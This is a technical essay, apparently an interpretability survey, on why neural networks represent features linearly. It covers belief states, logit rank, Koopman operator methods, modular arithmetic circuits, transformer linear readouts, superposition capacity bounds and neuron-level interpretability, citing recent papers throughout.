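One possible reason that belief states are even approximately linear is that probabilities suit some of the computation better than log-probabilities do. With log-probabilities, multiplying by the chance of a symbol becomes an addition, and dividing by the total becomes a subtraction. But applying the chain's transitions becomes nonlinear, because it requires adding probabilities. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about the exact update, which has to exponentiate the log-beliefs, apply the transition matrix and take logarithms again. The corrections that Piotrowski and colleagues found after attention are sums of probabilities, so they avoid this conversion.

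If the hidden state never changes, logarithms are the better choice. In the two-state process without switching, each "a" would add 0.98 to the log-odds of the first state and each "b" would subtract 1.25. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a similar model to describe how language models learn a task from examples in their prompt. In that model, evidence adds up in log-odds, but the total grows more slowly than the number of examples, and the resulting learning curves are S-shaped.

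The processes in the five-process experiment are independent, so the probability of a token is the product of five symbol probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. Three of the processes have three symbols and two have four, so 3·2 + 2·3 = 12 directions are enough for the log-probabilities of all 432 tokens. A readout linear in probabilities would need 242 directions. The softmax may therefore explain some of the apparent bias towards separate representations, at least in the last layer.

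*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) treats the two descriptions as coordinate systems. One is the text vector in the final layer, and the other is the average of the output word vectors, weighted by each word's probability. Each determines the other, but the map between them is nonlinear, so a straight line in one is generally curved in the other.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found such curves in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions matched that distribution. As they varied the mean, the activations followed a curve. When they moved the last layer's activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, the predicted distribution was much too wide at 500.

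Exact log-probabilities would have passed this test, because averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with equal spread gives a normal distribution halfway between them, while averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with two humps. Either the model's predictions were not exactly normal, perhaps in the tails, or the normalisation before the output layer made the path curve. The model did not represent the mean as a single global direction that could be steered without changing the spread.

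### Low rank in the logits of language models

If the output layer favours log-probabilities, we should look for linear structure in those too. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built a counterpart of the Hankel matrix from logits in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Each row corresponds to a past, and each column to a future together with a candidate next token. The entry is that token's logit after the past followed by the future, minus the average logit. They used up to 10,000 pasts and 10,000 futures, with 50 likely tokens for each future.

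They then measured the matrix's singular values, which indicate how much each direction contributes. For the language model OLMo-7b, the *i*-th singular value was roughly proportional to *i*^(−0.536). When the decay exponent is above 0.5, the rank needed to approximate the matrix to a given relative accuracy stays bounded as the matrix grows. Below 0.5, the required rank grows with the matrix. The exponent stayed about the same in smaller parts of the matrix. For OLMo-1b before training, it was only 0.374, so the architecture alone does not produce the low rank.

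But "low rank" is relative. If the exponent were exactly 0.536 for an infinite matrix, capturing half of its total squared size would take about 9,000 directions, and capturing 90% would take more than 10¹³. Approximations of much lower rank can still predict usefully. As the rank rose from 5 to 500, the average discrepancy between the approximate and true next-token distributions fell roughly as a power law.

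The structure also carries over to unrelated text. Golowich and colleagues scrambled the tokens of the futures into nonsense and found that many of the linear relationships between pasts remained. They then wrote the logits for a target prompt as a weighted sum of the logits for nonsense prompts, and used the same weights to generate a continuation. Over 15 tokens, the total discrepancy from OLMo-1b's own predictions was 4.95, compared with 14.41 when they chose the weights using only the first token after the prompt. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) reports that language models have significantly more structure in their logits than in their raw probabilities.

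Golowich and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the theorem about weighted automata. The matrix has rank at most *d* at every position exactly when some model with *d* hidden numbers generates the same text in the following way. After each token, the model multiplies the hidden numbers by a matrix that depends on the token and its position. This update is linear for a given token, without the division that belief states need. The model then applies a linear readout and a softmax to get the probabilities of the next token.

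A process can have low rank in one description but not in the other. The two-state process has Hankel rank 2, but its exact logit matrix has infinite rank because each longer future contributes logarithms of new functions of η₁. So low logit rank in a language model is not evidence that the text comes from a small hidden Markov model. Low logit rank also describes only the model's outputs. The theorem implies that some linearly updating state could produce them, but a transformer may encode the same information nonlinearly in its activations.

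## What Koopman methods and probes find in trained networks

Nobody knows the true state of the process that produces human text, so it is hard to say which features a language model should have. In a simulated physical system, we know both the state and the rule that changes it, so we can compare them with what a trained network represents.

### A car on a curve

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an experiment of this kind with the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car drives back and forth in a valley. The researchers trained a network to predict the next image of the car from its current state and a random push to the left or right. They then collected the image encoder's activations for many positions of the car. The activations lay along a curve, with those for nearby positions next to each other.

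When the researchers steered the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line from one position to another, the image became garbled. Some of the lines also passed through the activations for a third position, and the car jumped to that position. Goodfire doesn't report how often each kind of steering fails.

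This experiment is evidence against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which would place position along one direction because it is a single number. It isn't evidence against Koopman features, because lifted states usually lie on curves too. In the quadratic system, the states with *x*₂ = 0 lift to (*x*₁, 0, *x*₁²), which is a parabola. The midpoint of the lifts of *x*₁ = −1 and *x*₁ = 1 is (0, 0, 1), which is not the lift of any state. The exact matrix takes this midpoint to (0, 0.31, 0.81), although a system at (0, 0) would stay at (0, 0).

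Straight-line steering can therefore fail even when the updates are perfectly linear. We can't tell from this failure whether a linear probe could find the car's position, since a linear probe can read *x*₁ from every point on the parabola. The argument from forecasts to probes doesn't settle this either, because it covers the layer before a linear readout, and Goodfire steered the encoder's output, which the rest of the network then turns into an image.

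### Different architectures on the same system

If linear features come from the world, different architectures trained on the same data should learn the same ones. *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues, 2026) compared several architectures on seven simulated systems, some periodic and some chaotic. Each network received a window of past states and predicted the next 50.

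The coordinates of two networks are not directly comparable, so Kucukahmetler and colleagues described each activation vector by its similarity to the vectors for 80 fixed reference inputs. They described the true trajectories in the same way. They measured the alignment between two descriptions by average cosine similarity.

On the periodic systems, all architectures produced similar geometry. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection with three variables, they did not:

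| Network | Mean squared forecast error | Alignment with the true trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| Recurrent network | 0.010 | 0.91 |
| Echo state network | 0.010 | 0.34 |
| Feedforward network | 0.383 | 0.71 |

Networks from the same family generally resembled one another more than they resembled networks from other families, so the architecture affects the geometry. It is less clear whether the architecture affects which features are linear, because the alignment score ignores rotations and changes of overall scale but not other linear maps. Two networks could encode the same features linearly, with different strengths, and still get a low score. Kucukahmetler and colleagues also stress that a high score does not mean a network has recovered the system's state variables.

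The echo state network is the most interesting case for the architectural explanation because it forecasts about as well as the trained recurrent network, even though its internal weights are random and training fits only its linear readout. Random nonlinear functions of the past can therefore contain enough linearly readable information to forecast a chaotic system well. This means that a successful linear probe on a trained forecaster is weak evidence that training found the system's natural observables.

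### Modular addition

Modular addition shows more clearly the link between a task and the features that networks learn. Addition modulo *p* is arithmetic on a clock with *p* hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. Repeatedly adding 1 modulo 12 gives the turning pointer from earlier, whose cosine and sine form a closed pair.

The same pair works for adding any number. For a whole-number frequency *k*, let

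*e*ₖ(*a*) = cos(2π*ka*/*p*) + *i* sin(2π*ka*/*p*).

Then *e*ₖ(*a* + *b*) = *e*ₖ(*b*)·*e*ₖ(*a*), so *e*ₖ is a Koopman eigenfunction of the system that adds *b* at each step, and its eigenvalue is *e*ₖ(*b*). When *k* = 1, the number 7 is at 210 degrees on the clock and 8 is at 240 degrees. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, where 3 is.

In 2023 a group led by Nanda found that a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 represents numbers by cosines and sines at a few frequencies. Goodfire cites this work, along with a paper by Zhong and colleagues from the same year, as evidence that networks arrange numbers in circular loops. The network combines the waves for *a* and *b* into waves for *a* + *b*, and can then score each candidate answer *c* by

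cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*) = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b*)/*p*)·cos(2π*kc*/*p*) + sin(2π*k*(*a* + *b*)/*p*)·sin(2π*kc*/*p*).

For each *c*, this is a weighted sum of the cosine and sine for *a* + *b*, so a linear readout can compute it. The correct answer scores 1, but with a single frequency and *p* = 113, some wrong answers score 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the gap between right and wrong answers, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores lower at another.

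The linear readout and the symmetry of the task together explain why the last layer contains waves. Suppose the logit for *c* depends only on the difference between *c* and the correct answer *s* = *a* + *b*. As functions of *s*, the logits are then shifted copies *f*(*s* − *c*) of one function *f*. These copies span the same space as the cosines and sines that make up *f*. Since each logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, the last layer must linearly encode those cosines and sines. The next section describes an experiment on modular division that tests the role of the linear readout by replacing it with a nonlinear one.

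The symmetry doesn't determine which frequencies the network uses. There are 56 to choose from when *p* = 113, and any one of them is enough to identify the answer. The network uses surprisingly few, and the eigenfunctions alone cannot explain why. Finding that it used all of them would mean little, because every function of a number modulo 113 is a sum of these waves.

### Networks with linear updates built in

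Koopman autoencoders, such as the one by Lusch and colleagues, use a matrix to update the latent vector that the encoder produces, so their updates are linear by design. If linear updates made prediction easier in general, these networks should make good long forecasts.

Fathi, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Course Correcting Koopman Representations*, found that the forecasts often drift from the true trajectory. They trained autoencoders with a latent vector of 128 numbers on the first 500 steps of simulated trajectories and then forecast 1,000 steps. They also tried correcting the drift with periodic re-encoding, which decodes the latent vector into a state every so often and encodes that state again. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, for models with a linear decoder. The last two columns are for models that update the latent vector with a small neural network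 instead of a matrix.

| System | Matrix | Matrix, with re-encoding | Neural network | Neural network, with re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9.20 | 0.18 | 10.72 | 0.08 |
| Duffing oscillator | 20.54 | 1.07 | 5.79 | 0.57 |
| Predators and prey | 1.63 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.29 |

The figures with re-encoding are slightly too favorable because they use the best of four intervals, from 10 to 100 steps, but the improvement is still large.

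All three systems follow closed orbits whose period varies from orbit to orbit. As with the pendulum earlier, this means no finite closed set can encode where a system is on its orbit. A fixed matrix has fixed frequencies, so its forecasts gradually drift out of phase with the system. The pendulum is especially hard to forecast because Fathi and colleagues released it within 10 degrees of upright, where small differences in energy change the period a lot.

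Re-encoding helped every system except a continuous-time relative of the quadratic system, which has an exact closed set of three observables. Its error after 100 steps, on the same scale, was 0.02 without re-encoding and 0.03 with it.

Fathi and colleagues point out that forecasts also drift because many latent vectors decode to the same state. In the quadratic system, a decoder that keeps only the first two numbers turns both (1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1.1) into the state (1, 2). But the matrix predicts *x*₂ = 1.31 from the first vector and 1.341 from the second, so two forecasts can pass through the same state and then separate, which is impossible in the real system. Re-encoding fixes this by recomputing the third number as the square of the first, but re-encoding at every step is not ideal because the small errors of the encoder and decoder then accumulate faster.

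Nagdi, Nikolados and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Koopman Operator using Attention Free Transformers*, found a similar pattern. They added a short memory of past latent vectors to a Koopman autoencoder and re-encoded whenever a statistical test detected drift. On a Duffing oscillator, the error after 200 steps was 0.129 for the plain autoencoder, 0.043 with memory and 0.011 with both additions. By 1,000 steps most of this advantage was gone. On a model of three genes that settles into a regular cycle, re-encoding raised the error to about 0.004, while the version with memory alone stayed at or below 0.0005 for 1,000 steps. A stable cycle can have a small linear description, so there was less drift to correct. Nagdi and colleagues think re-encoding disturbed the phase of the forecast.

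### Why projecting back to the state helps

Re-encoding at every step changes what kind of model this is. Let Ψ(*x*) be the list of learned observables, *K* the matrix that updates it and *P* a matrix that reads the state from the list. The forecast is then

next *x* = *PK*Ψ(*x*).

Buzhardt, Constante-Amores and Graham (2025) point out in *On the relationship between Koopman operator approximations and neural ordinary differential equations* that this is just a neural network with a linear last layer. Since Ψ is nonlinear, the forecast is a nonlinear function of the state. The continuous-time version is a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network outputs the rate at which the state changes.

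They compared forecasts with and without the projection on the Lorenz system and on a nine-variable model of turbulent flow, using the same observables and the same matrix. The forecasts without the projection quickly diverged from the truth. With the projection, the relative error after one Lyapunov time (roughly the time in which a small error grows by a factor of 2.7) was below 2% on the Lorenz system and below 3% on the turbulent flow.

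The chaotic rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) shows how the same observables can fail in one case and work in the other. Take the list (1, *x*, *x*²). The next value of *x* is 4*x* − 4*x*², an exact weighted sum of the list, but the next value of *x*² also involves *x*³ and *x*⁴. If we fit the best matrix to a very long trajectory and start at 0.3, we get these forecasts:

| Step | True value | Matrix alone | With projection at every step |
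|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.538 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.500 | 0.994 |

Used alone, the matrix predicts the first step correctly and then predicts the long-run average at every step after that. With projection, the model recomputes *x*² from its latest forecast of *x*, so it never has to predict *x*² linearly. The next state only has to be a weighted sum of the model's observables, which don't have to form a closed set.

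Linear updates are therefore largely unnecessary in a network that takes its own predictions as input, such as a language model generating text one token at a time. The model adds each token to its input and computes its activations from the tokens, so the activations cannot drift away from those that some real sequence would produce.

Linear updates can also reduce accuracy. Fathi and colleagues got lower errors with nonlinear updates on all three systems in the table once they used re-encoding. On the Lorenz system, Kucukahmetler and colleagues found that carrying the latent vector forward with a fixed matrix raised the recurrent network's error from 0.010 to 0.126. It did not raise the feedforward network's error, and no variant was best on every system. Networks trained only to predict probably don't develop linear updates in general, except perhaps when the system has a small closed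 set. But this evidence is indirect, because a model that can use nonlinear updates may still learn nearly linear ones. To check, we would have to fit a matrix to the activations of unconstrained networks.

### The network as the dynamical system

Naiman and Azencot (2023), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*, fitted such a matrix. They trained a recurrent network to classify film reviews as positive or negative and recorded its hidden state, a list of 256 numbers, after each word. They then computed the matrix from these hidden states using a variant of dynamic mode decomposition.

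Four eigenvalues of the matrix had absolute values above 0.99, so the corresponding components of the hidden state fade slowly. With an absolute value of 0.9942, for instance, a component takes about 119 words to halve. Two of the four components grew at positive words such as "amazing", and the other two at negative words such as "muddled". Another eigenvector responded to phrases such as "not bad". When Naiman and Azencot replaced the hidden states with the matrix's predictions, the classifications agreed with the network's own in over 99% of cases. For a second network, which detects abnormal heartbeats, the agreement was over 97%.

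Of the studies that treat a network as the dynamical system, this one is the most informative about the original activations, because it only rotates and truncates them before fitting the matrix. But high agreement does not require the network's updates to be linear. The method discards the input words, so the matrix makes the same prediction whether the next word is "amazing" or "muddled". It starts each prediction from the network's actual previous state, and a single word rarely changes the verdict on a whole review. Predicting that the hidden state stays the same might therefore work nearly as well, and would be a useful baseline. The slow components do show that the network accumulates sentiment over many words, as we would expect from a network trained to predict the sentiment of the whole review.

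Other studies treat a network's layers as the time steps. In *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2026) replaced a nonlinear layer of a trained network with a linear operator. Accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fell only from 97.2% to 95.8%, which could suggest that the layer was already almost linear.

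The lift makes that conclusion doubtful. Aswani and colleagues used time-delayed coordinates as observables, stacking the activations from successive steps into one long vector. This vector contains the results of more than one step of the network's nonlinear computation before the linear operator acts on it. MNIST is also an easy test, since a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets about 92% of the digits right.

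A suitable lift can make any layer linear, even one with random weights. If the layer turns activations *h* into *G*(*h*), we can lift *h* to the pair (*h*, *G*(*h*)). A matrix that selects the second half of this pair then reproduces the layer exactly. Listing an observable's future values makes any system linear for a fixed number of steps in the same way.

Aswani and Jabari (2026), in *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, trained the lift directly. Their autoencoder learns a latent space in which a linear operator carries a network's representations from input to output. They edited this operator to make the model forget a chosen class of MNIST digits. This may be a useful way to edit a model, but because the autoencoder is trained to find a space where the updates are linear, we can't infer from its success whether the original activations were linear.

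These experiments provide even less evidence about the world, because the system they describe is the network's own computation. A step from one layer to the next need not correspond to any change in what the input describes. A better test would fix the lift in advance, or use no lift, and apply the same procedure to networks with random weights and to networks trained on different data. If the trained networks were more linear than the random ones, training would be responsible. If that difference appeared only for data from systems with small linear descriptions, it would be evidence that the linearity comes from the world.

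### Are transformers Koopman models?

Mezić (2023) claims more broadly in *Operator is the Model* that the transformers in large language models "are in fact Koopman operator-based architectures", and compares the two step by step. A transformer first represents each word by a vector with a single 1, which corresponds to an observable indicating that word. The words in its context then correspond to time-delayed observables. Attention forms weighted sums of these observables, and the next part of the layer transforms the sums nonlinearly, as a Koopman method might to find better observables.

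The analogy leaves out the main feature of a linear Koopman model, a fixed matrix that takes the observables from one time step to the next. Transformers have no such matrix, and their usual training objective doesn't reward linear updates. Attention weights also depend on the text, so attention as a whole is not a linear function of the observables.

Mezić also uses "Koopman" broadly, to include nonlinear models. In this framework, a system may have a finite linear representation if its spectrum is discrete, while a continuous spectrum calls for a nonlinear one. Mezić gives the example of the rule *x* → *x* + sin *x*. To make it linear, we would have to add sin *x* to the list of observables, then sin(*x* + sin *x*), and so on. But *x* determines its own next value, so *x* alone is a complete nonlinear representation. A transformer could be a Koopman model in this sense without having any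 linear features.

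## How linear readouts in the architecture can force linear features

A transformer as a whole is nonlinear, but its layers read the residual stream through matrices. Each matrix output is a weighted sum of activations, like the output of a linear probe. If a network gets a feature directly from one of these outputs, it must represent the feature in a form that a weighted sum can recover, regardless of the data.

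### Where a transformer reads its residual stream

An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, describes attention and feed-forward layers in the same way. Both read the residual stream through a linear projection and write to it by adding another. The parts of a transformer differ mainly in what happens after the reading:

| Part | What the matrices compute | What happens next |
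|---|---|---|
| Attention, query and key matrices | Two vectors per position, whose dot products score pairs of positions | A softmax turns the scores into attention weights |
| Attention, value and output matrices | The information to copy from each position | A weighted average over positions |
| Feed-forward layer, input weights | One weighted sum per neuron (two in many recent models) | A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately |
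| Final output layer | One logit per possible next token | A softmax turns the logits into probabilities |

Given the attention weights, the path through the value and output matrices is entirely linear. Suppose the residual stream at position *j* contains a feature with strength *αⱼ* along a direction *v*, and that position has attention weight *aⱼ*. The layer then adds

(*a*₁*α*₁ + *a*₂*α*₂ + …)·*W*ₒ*W*ᵥ*v*

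to the stream, where *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ are the value and output matrices. The feature moves to another fixed direction, and its new strength is a weighted average of the old ones. With weights 0.75 and 0.25 and strengths 2 and 0, for example, the new strength is 1.5.

For a fixed query position, the attention score is a weighted sum of the activations at the other position. The weights change with the query, so the query and key matrices don't single out one fixed direction.

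### The theorem of Saurez, Lee and Har

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn the idea into a theorem. They assume that

- every layer adds its output to the residual stream;
- the value and output matrices and the final output layer act on the stream as linear maps;
- the network uses the same parameters at every position;
- the logits are *Wh*, where *h* is the final activation vector and *W* is the matrix of the output layer.

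They call a feature *f* communicable if at least two contexts share a value of it and a linear interface can recover that value. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower", for instance, share a value. For the output layer, the second condition requires a list of weights φ such that

φ·*Wh*(*c*) = *g*(*f*(*c*)) for every context *c*,

where *g* turns the feature's values into numbers. The theorem is that every communicable feature has a subspace, the same in all contexts, that contains everything the interface reads about it.

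To prove this, let *w* = *W*ᵀφ. Then φ·*Wh*(*c*) = *w*·*h*(*c*), so *w*·*h*(*c*) = *g*(*f*(*c*)). If two contexts have the same feature value, their activation vectors have the same dot product with *w* and can differ only in directions perpendicular to it. The component along *w* therefore encodes the feature, and *w* is the same for every context.

In the toy network from the first section, the French probe is *w* = (1, −1). French text has the activations (2, 1) in the present tense and (3, 2) in the past tense. The difference is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to *w*.

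Real transformers also normalise the residual stream before each reading, dividing the vector by a measure of its size. Saurez and colleagues show that a feature with a fixed direction still has a fixed direction afterwards, but its strength is divided by a number that depends on everything else in the vector. Normalisation therefore preserves the sign of a reading but not its exact size.

The theorem provides a probe, the direction *w*, but not a steering vector, which for French in the toy network is (2, 1). Saurez and colleagues also argue that the activation vector for a token such as "France" points along the direction of the matching feature. This requires the token to express little else, so whether it holds is partly an empirical question. They tested it on the attention heads of Llama 3 8B. In four sets of classes, the vector for a class name was more similar to examples of its own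 class than to examples of the others in 86.0% to 97.6% of heads. When they used the class-name vectors as directions, without any training, the best head sorted descriptions of animals into six classes with 84% accuracy.

These results are evidence that trained language models have shared directions. They can't show that linear interfaces cause these directions, because every model tested has linear interfaces.

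### Which features the theorem covers

The weakness of the theorem is that linear decodability is part of the definition of "communicable". A language model might have 50,000 possible tokens and activation vectors of length 4,000. If the columns of *W* are linearly independent, as they normally are at these sizes, every vector *w* equals *W*ᵀφ for some φ. A weighted sum of logits can then do anything that a weighted sum of activations can, so a feature is communicable exactly when it has an exact linear probe. (This assumes that *g* gives different values different numbers. Otherwise φ = 0 would make every feature communicable.)

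So the theorem shows only that features with a linear probe have a direction. It doesn't let us predict which features have a linear probe. "French or past tense, but not both" has no linear probe in the toy network, so it is not communicable there and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

To predict which features will be linear, we need to know what the network must output. As we saw with the softmax, the last layer of an accurate language model must linearly encode differences between log-probabilities. This conclusion isn't circular, but it covers only the last layer and depends on the data and the training objective as well as the architecture.

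Inside the network, nothing outside fixes what a layer has to read. A feed-forward layer can also recover features that no linear probe could. In Othello, a disc's colour is the product *mp*, where *m* (+1 or −1) encodes whose disc it is and *p* whose turn it is. If ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then

*mp* = ReLU(*m* + *p*) + ReLU(−*m* − *p*) − 1.

Two neurons that read *m* + *p* and −*m* − *p* are therefore enough to compute the colour. A network could use colour at this point without storing it along a direction in any earlier layer.

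The better argument for linear features inside the network is that later layers need less computation to use them. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in a single step. Decoding a nonlinear feature takes extra neurons and at least one extra layer. Because the residual stream keeps what one layer writes available to all later layers, decoding such a feature once and writing the result along a direction takes less computation than decoding it again in every layer that needs it.

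The same consideration limits the thought experiment in which we distort a layer's activations and undo the distortion before the next layer. The next layer's matrix can absorb the correction only if the distortion is linear. The network has to use some of its capacity to undo a nonlinear distortion.

### Replacing the linear readout

Saurez and colleagues used division modulo 97 to test the role of the readout. In this task, *a*/*b* is the number *c* for which *bc* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by 97. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and division subtracts the exponents. The circles that suit modular addition therefore also work for division if the numbers follow the order 1, 5, 25, 28 and so on.

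In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer whose final output layer was a small nonlinear network instead of a matrix. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations to give the same answers, without letting its training affect the transformer. The nonlinear output layer reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while the linear probe reached about 20% and guessing would give about 1%. The number embeddings, the vectors that represent the transformer's inputs, were scattered instead of forming a circle.

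With some random seeds, however, the transformer found the Fourier solution, in which the numbers lie on circles, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

The failed probes are good evidence that the readout matters. The task is naturally described in terms of circles and the training procedure was ordinary, but this was not enough to make the answer linearly readable once the head could decode something else. The runs with circles are evidence for a second influence. Nothing in the output layer required linear features there, so the task or the training must have made them more likely.

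Saurez and colleagues don't report how many seeds they ran, so we can't tell how strong that second influence is. They also report no results for the same transformer with a linear output layer. If that model were accurate, a linear probe would be bound to succeed, because the output layer is itself a linear probe. Comparing how often circles appear in the embeddings under each kind of head would be more informative.

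A nonlinear head normally ends in a matrix, so its last hidden layer still has to encode the logits linearly, and the experiment has moved the linear features one stage later instead of removing them. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary transformer, where the later layers act as a nonlinear head for the earlier ones. The output layer therefore can't explain why linear probes recover the board in Othello-GPT well before the last layer. For those earlier layers, we need either the argument that reading nonlinear features takes more computation or an explanation based on training.

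### Why linear codes tolerate overlap

A language model probably uses many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features have to share space. Suppose feature *j* has strength *xⱼ* and adds *xⱼWⱼ* to the activations. A probe *bᵢ* for feature *i* then reads

*xᵢ*(*bᵢ*·*Wᵢ*) + the sum of *xⱼ*(*bᵢ*·*Wⱼ*) over all other features *j*.

The second part is called interference. It grows in proportion to the overlap, so a small overlap causes only a small error.

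Nonlinear codes can be much more fragile than linear ones. A network could pack two digits into one number, for example by writing 3 and 7 as 3.7. If an overlapping feature adds 0.4, the result is 4.1 and both digits are wrong. With a linear code, the same disturbance would shift a reading by 0.4.

Consider three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees. The dot product of any two is −0.5. If we use the same directions as probes, we get these readings:

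| Active features, each with strength 1 | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one active feature, a ReLU removes all the interference. With two, the readings still identify the right features but are only half as large, and with three, all the information is lost. Sharing space therefore works best for features that are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features were often active, but stored more than two when they were rarely active.

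### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that a layer's activations are a sum of feature vectors, each weighted by its feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that linear probes can recover those strengths from the activations. They ask how many dimensions *d* a layer needs to store *m* features when at most *k* are active at once, all strengths lie between −1 and 1, and the probes must recover every strength to within ε.

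If the decoder can be nonlinear, classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of *k*² log *m* are enough and that at least about (*k*²/log *k*)·log(*m*/*k*) are necessary. For a million features, the formulas give:

| Active features *k* | Nonlinear decoding, sufficient | Linear decoding, necessary | Linear decoding, sufficient |
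|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |
| 30 | 312 | 2,756 | 12,434 |

These numbers leave out constants that differ between the columns and depend on ε, so only the growth within each column is meaningful. Tripling the number of active features multiplies the requirement for nonlinear decoding by 2.7 and the two bounds for linear decoding by 5.5 and 9.

The proof that *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough uses random directions. If every pair of directions has a dot product smaller than ε/*k*, the interference from *k* active features is below ε. Random vectors with entries ±1/√*d* can meet this condition once *d* exceeds 4*k*² ln(*m*)/ε². For a million features, with ten active at once and an error of at most 0.5, which is small enough to tell "on" from "off", this requires about 22,000 dimensions. A billion features require about 33,000, so a linear code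 can hold a thousand times as many features in 1.5 times as many dimensions, provided that still no more than ten are active at once.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, so they hold even for a set of ten features whose overlaps with a probe all have the same sign. In a randomly chosen set, the overlaps partly cancel, and a similar calculation shows that about 1,500 dimensions are enough to read all million features correctly at least 99% of the time. Real text falls between these two cases because some features tend to occur together.

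The capacity results show that networks have room for linear features, but they don't explain why networks would have them. A nonlinear decoder would save more space, but the one in the classical result has to search for the set of feature strengths with the smallest total size that fits the activations, which a single layer can't do. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a constant and an increasing activation function to each probe doesn't lower the order of growth of the space required for on-or-off features, since such a function can't separate cases that the weighted sum ranks wrongly. They leave open how much space a two-layer decoder could save.

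Their analysis also allows some unexpected geometry. Suppose *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *p* and *q* are nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, and feature *i* is represented by *cᵢ* + 3*p* and probed with *cᵢ* + 3*q*. The probes work because only the *cᵢ* parts overlap. But any two features' representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while a feature's own probe and representation vectors have a similarity of only about 0.1. Accurate readings require each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but they don't require the representation vectors to be perpendicular to one another. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, each feature's probe and representation vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the representation vectors must also be nearly perpendicular to one another.

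### After the reading

A layer can read a feature linearly and still respond to it in a highly nonlinear way. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the length to which the vector is scaled. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task.

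Ordinary neurons can produce such effects. If several neurons read the same strength *s* along one direction, the next layer can compute

ReLU(*s* − 1) − 2·ReLU(*s* − 2) + ReLU(*s* − 3),

which is 1 at *s* = 2 and 0 whenever *s* is below 1 or above 3. A behaviour that depends on this quantity appears at a medium strength and disappears at a high one, although every reading is linear.

Hewitt optimised the vectors for this purpose, so the experiments don't show that ordinary text produces anything similar, though Hewitt rejects the idea that such vectors are less natural than those from other methods. Linear interfaces guarantee only that a weighted sum is available to the next layer, so doubling a steering vector may not double its effect.

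### Why individual neurons are special

The matrices that read the residual stream can compensate for a rotation of it, so they give it no preferred axes. A rotation inside a feed-forward layer can't be compensated for in this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the rotation changes the result, the individual neurons are meaningful axes in a way that arbitrary directions are not.

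The output of a feed-forward layer is also linear in its neurons. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the total is *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …. This is the form that the linear representation hypothesis requires. If each neuron's activation were a feature, the architecture would guarantee a linear representation of those features. Whether neurons correspond to understandable features is an empirical question, and the evidence has shifted recently.

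*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders after concluding that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour.

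*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went further and argued that most neurons can be understood on their own. In the language model Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. By a preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

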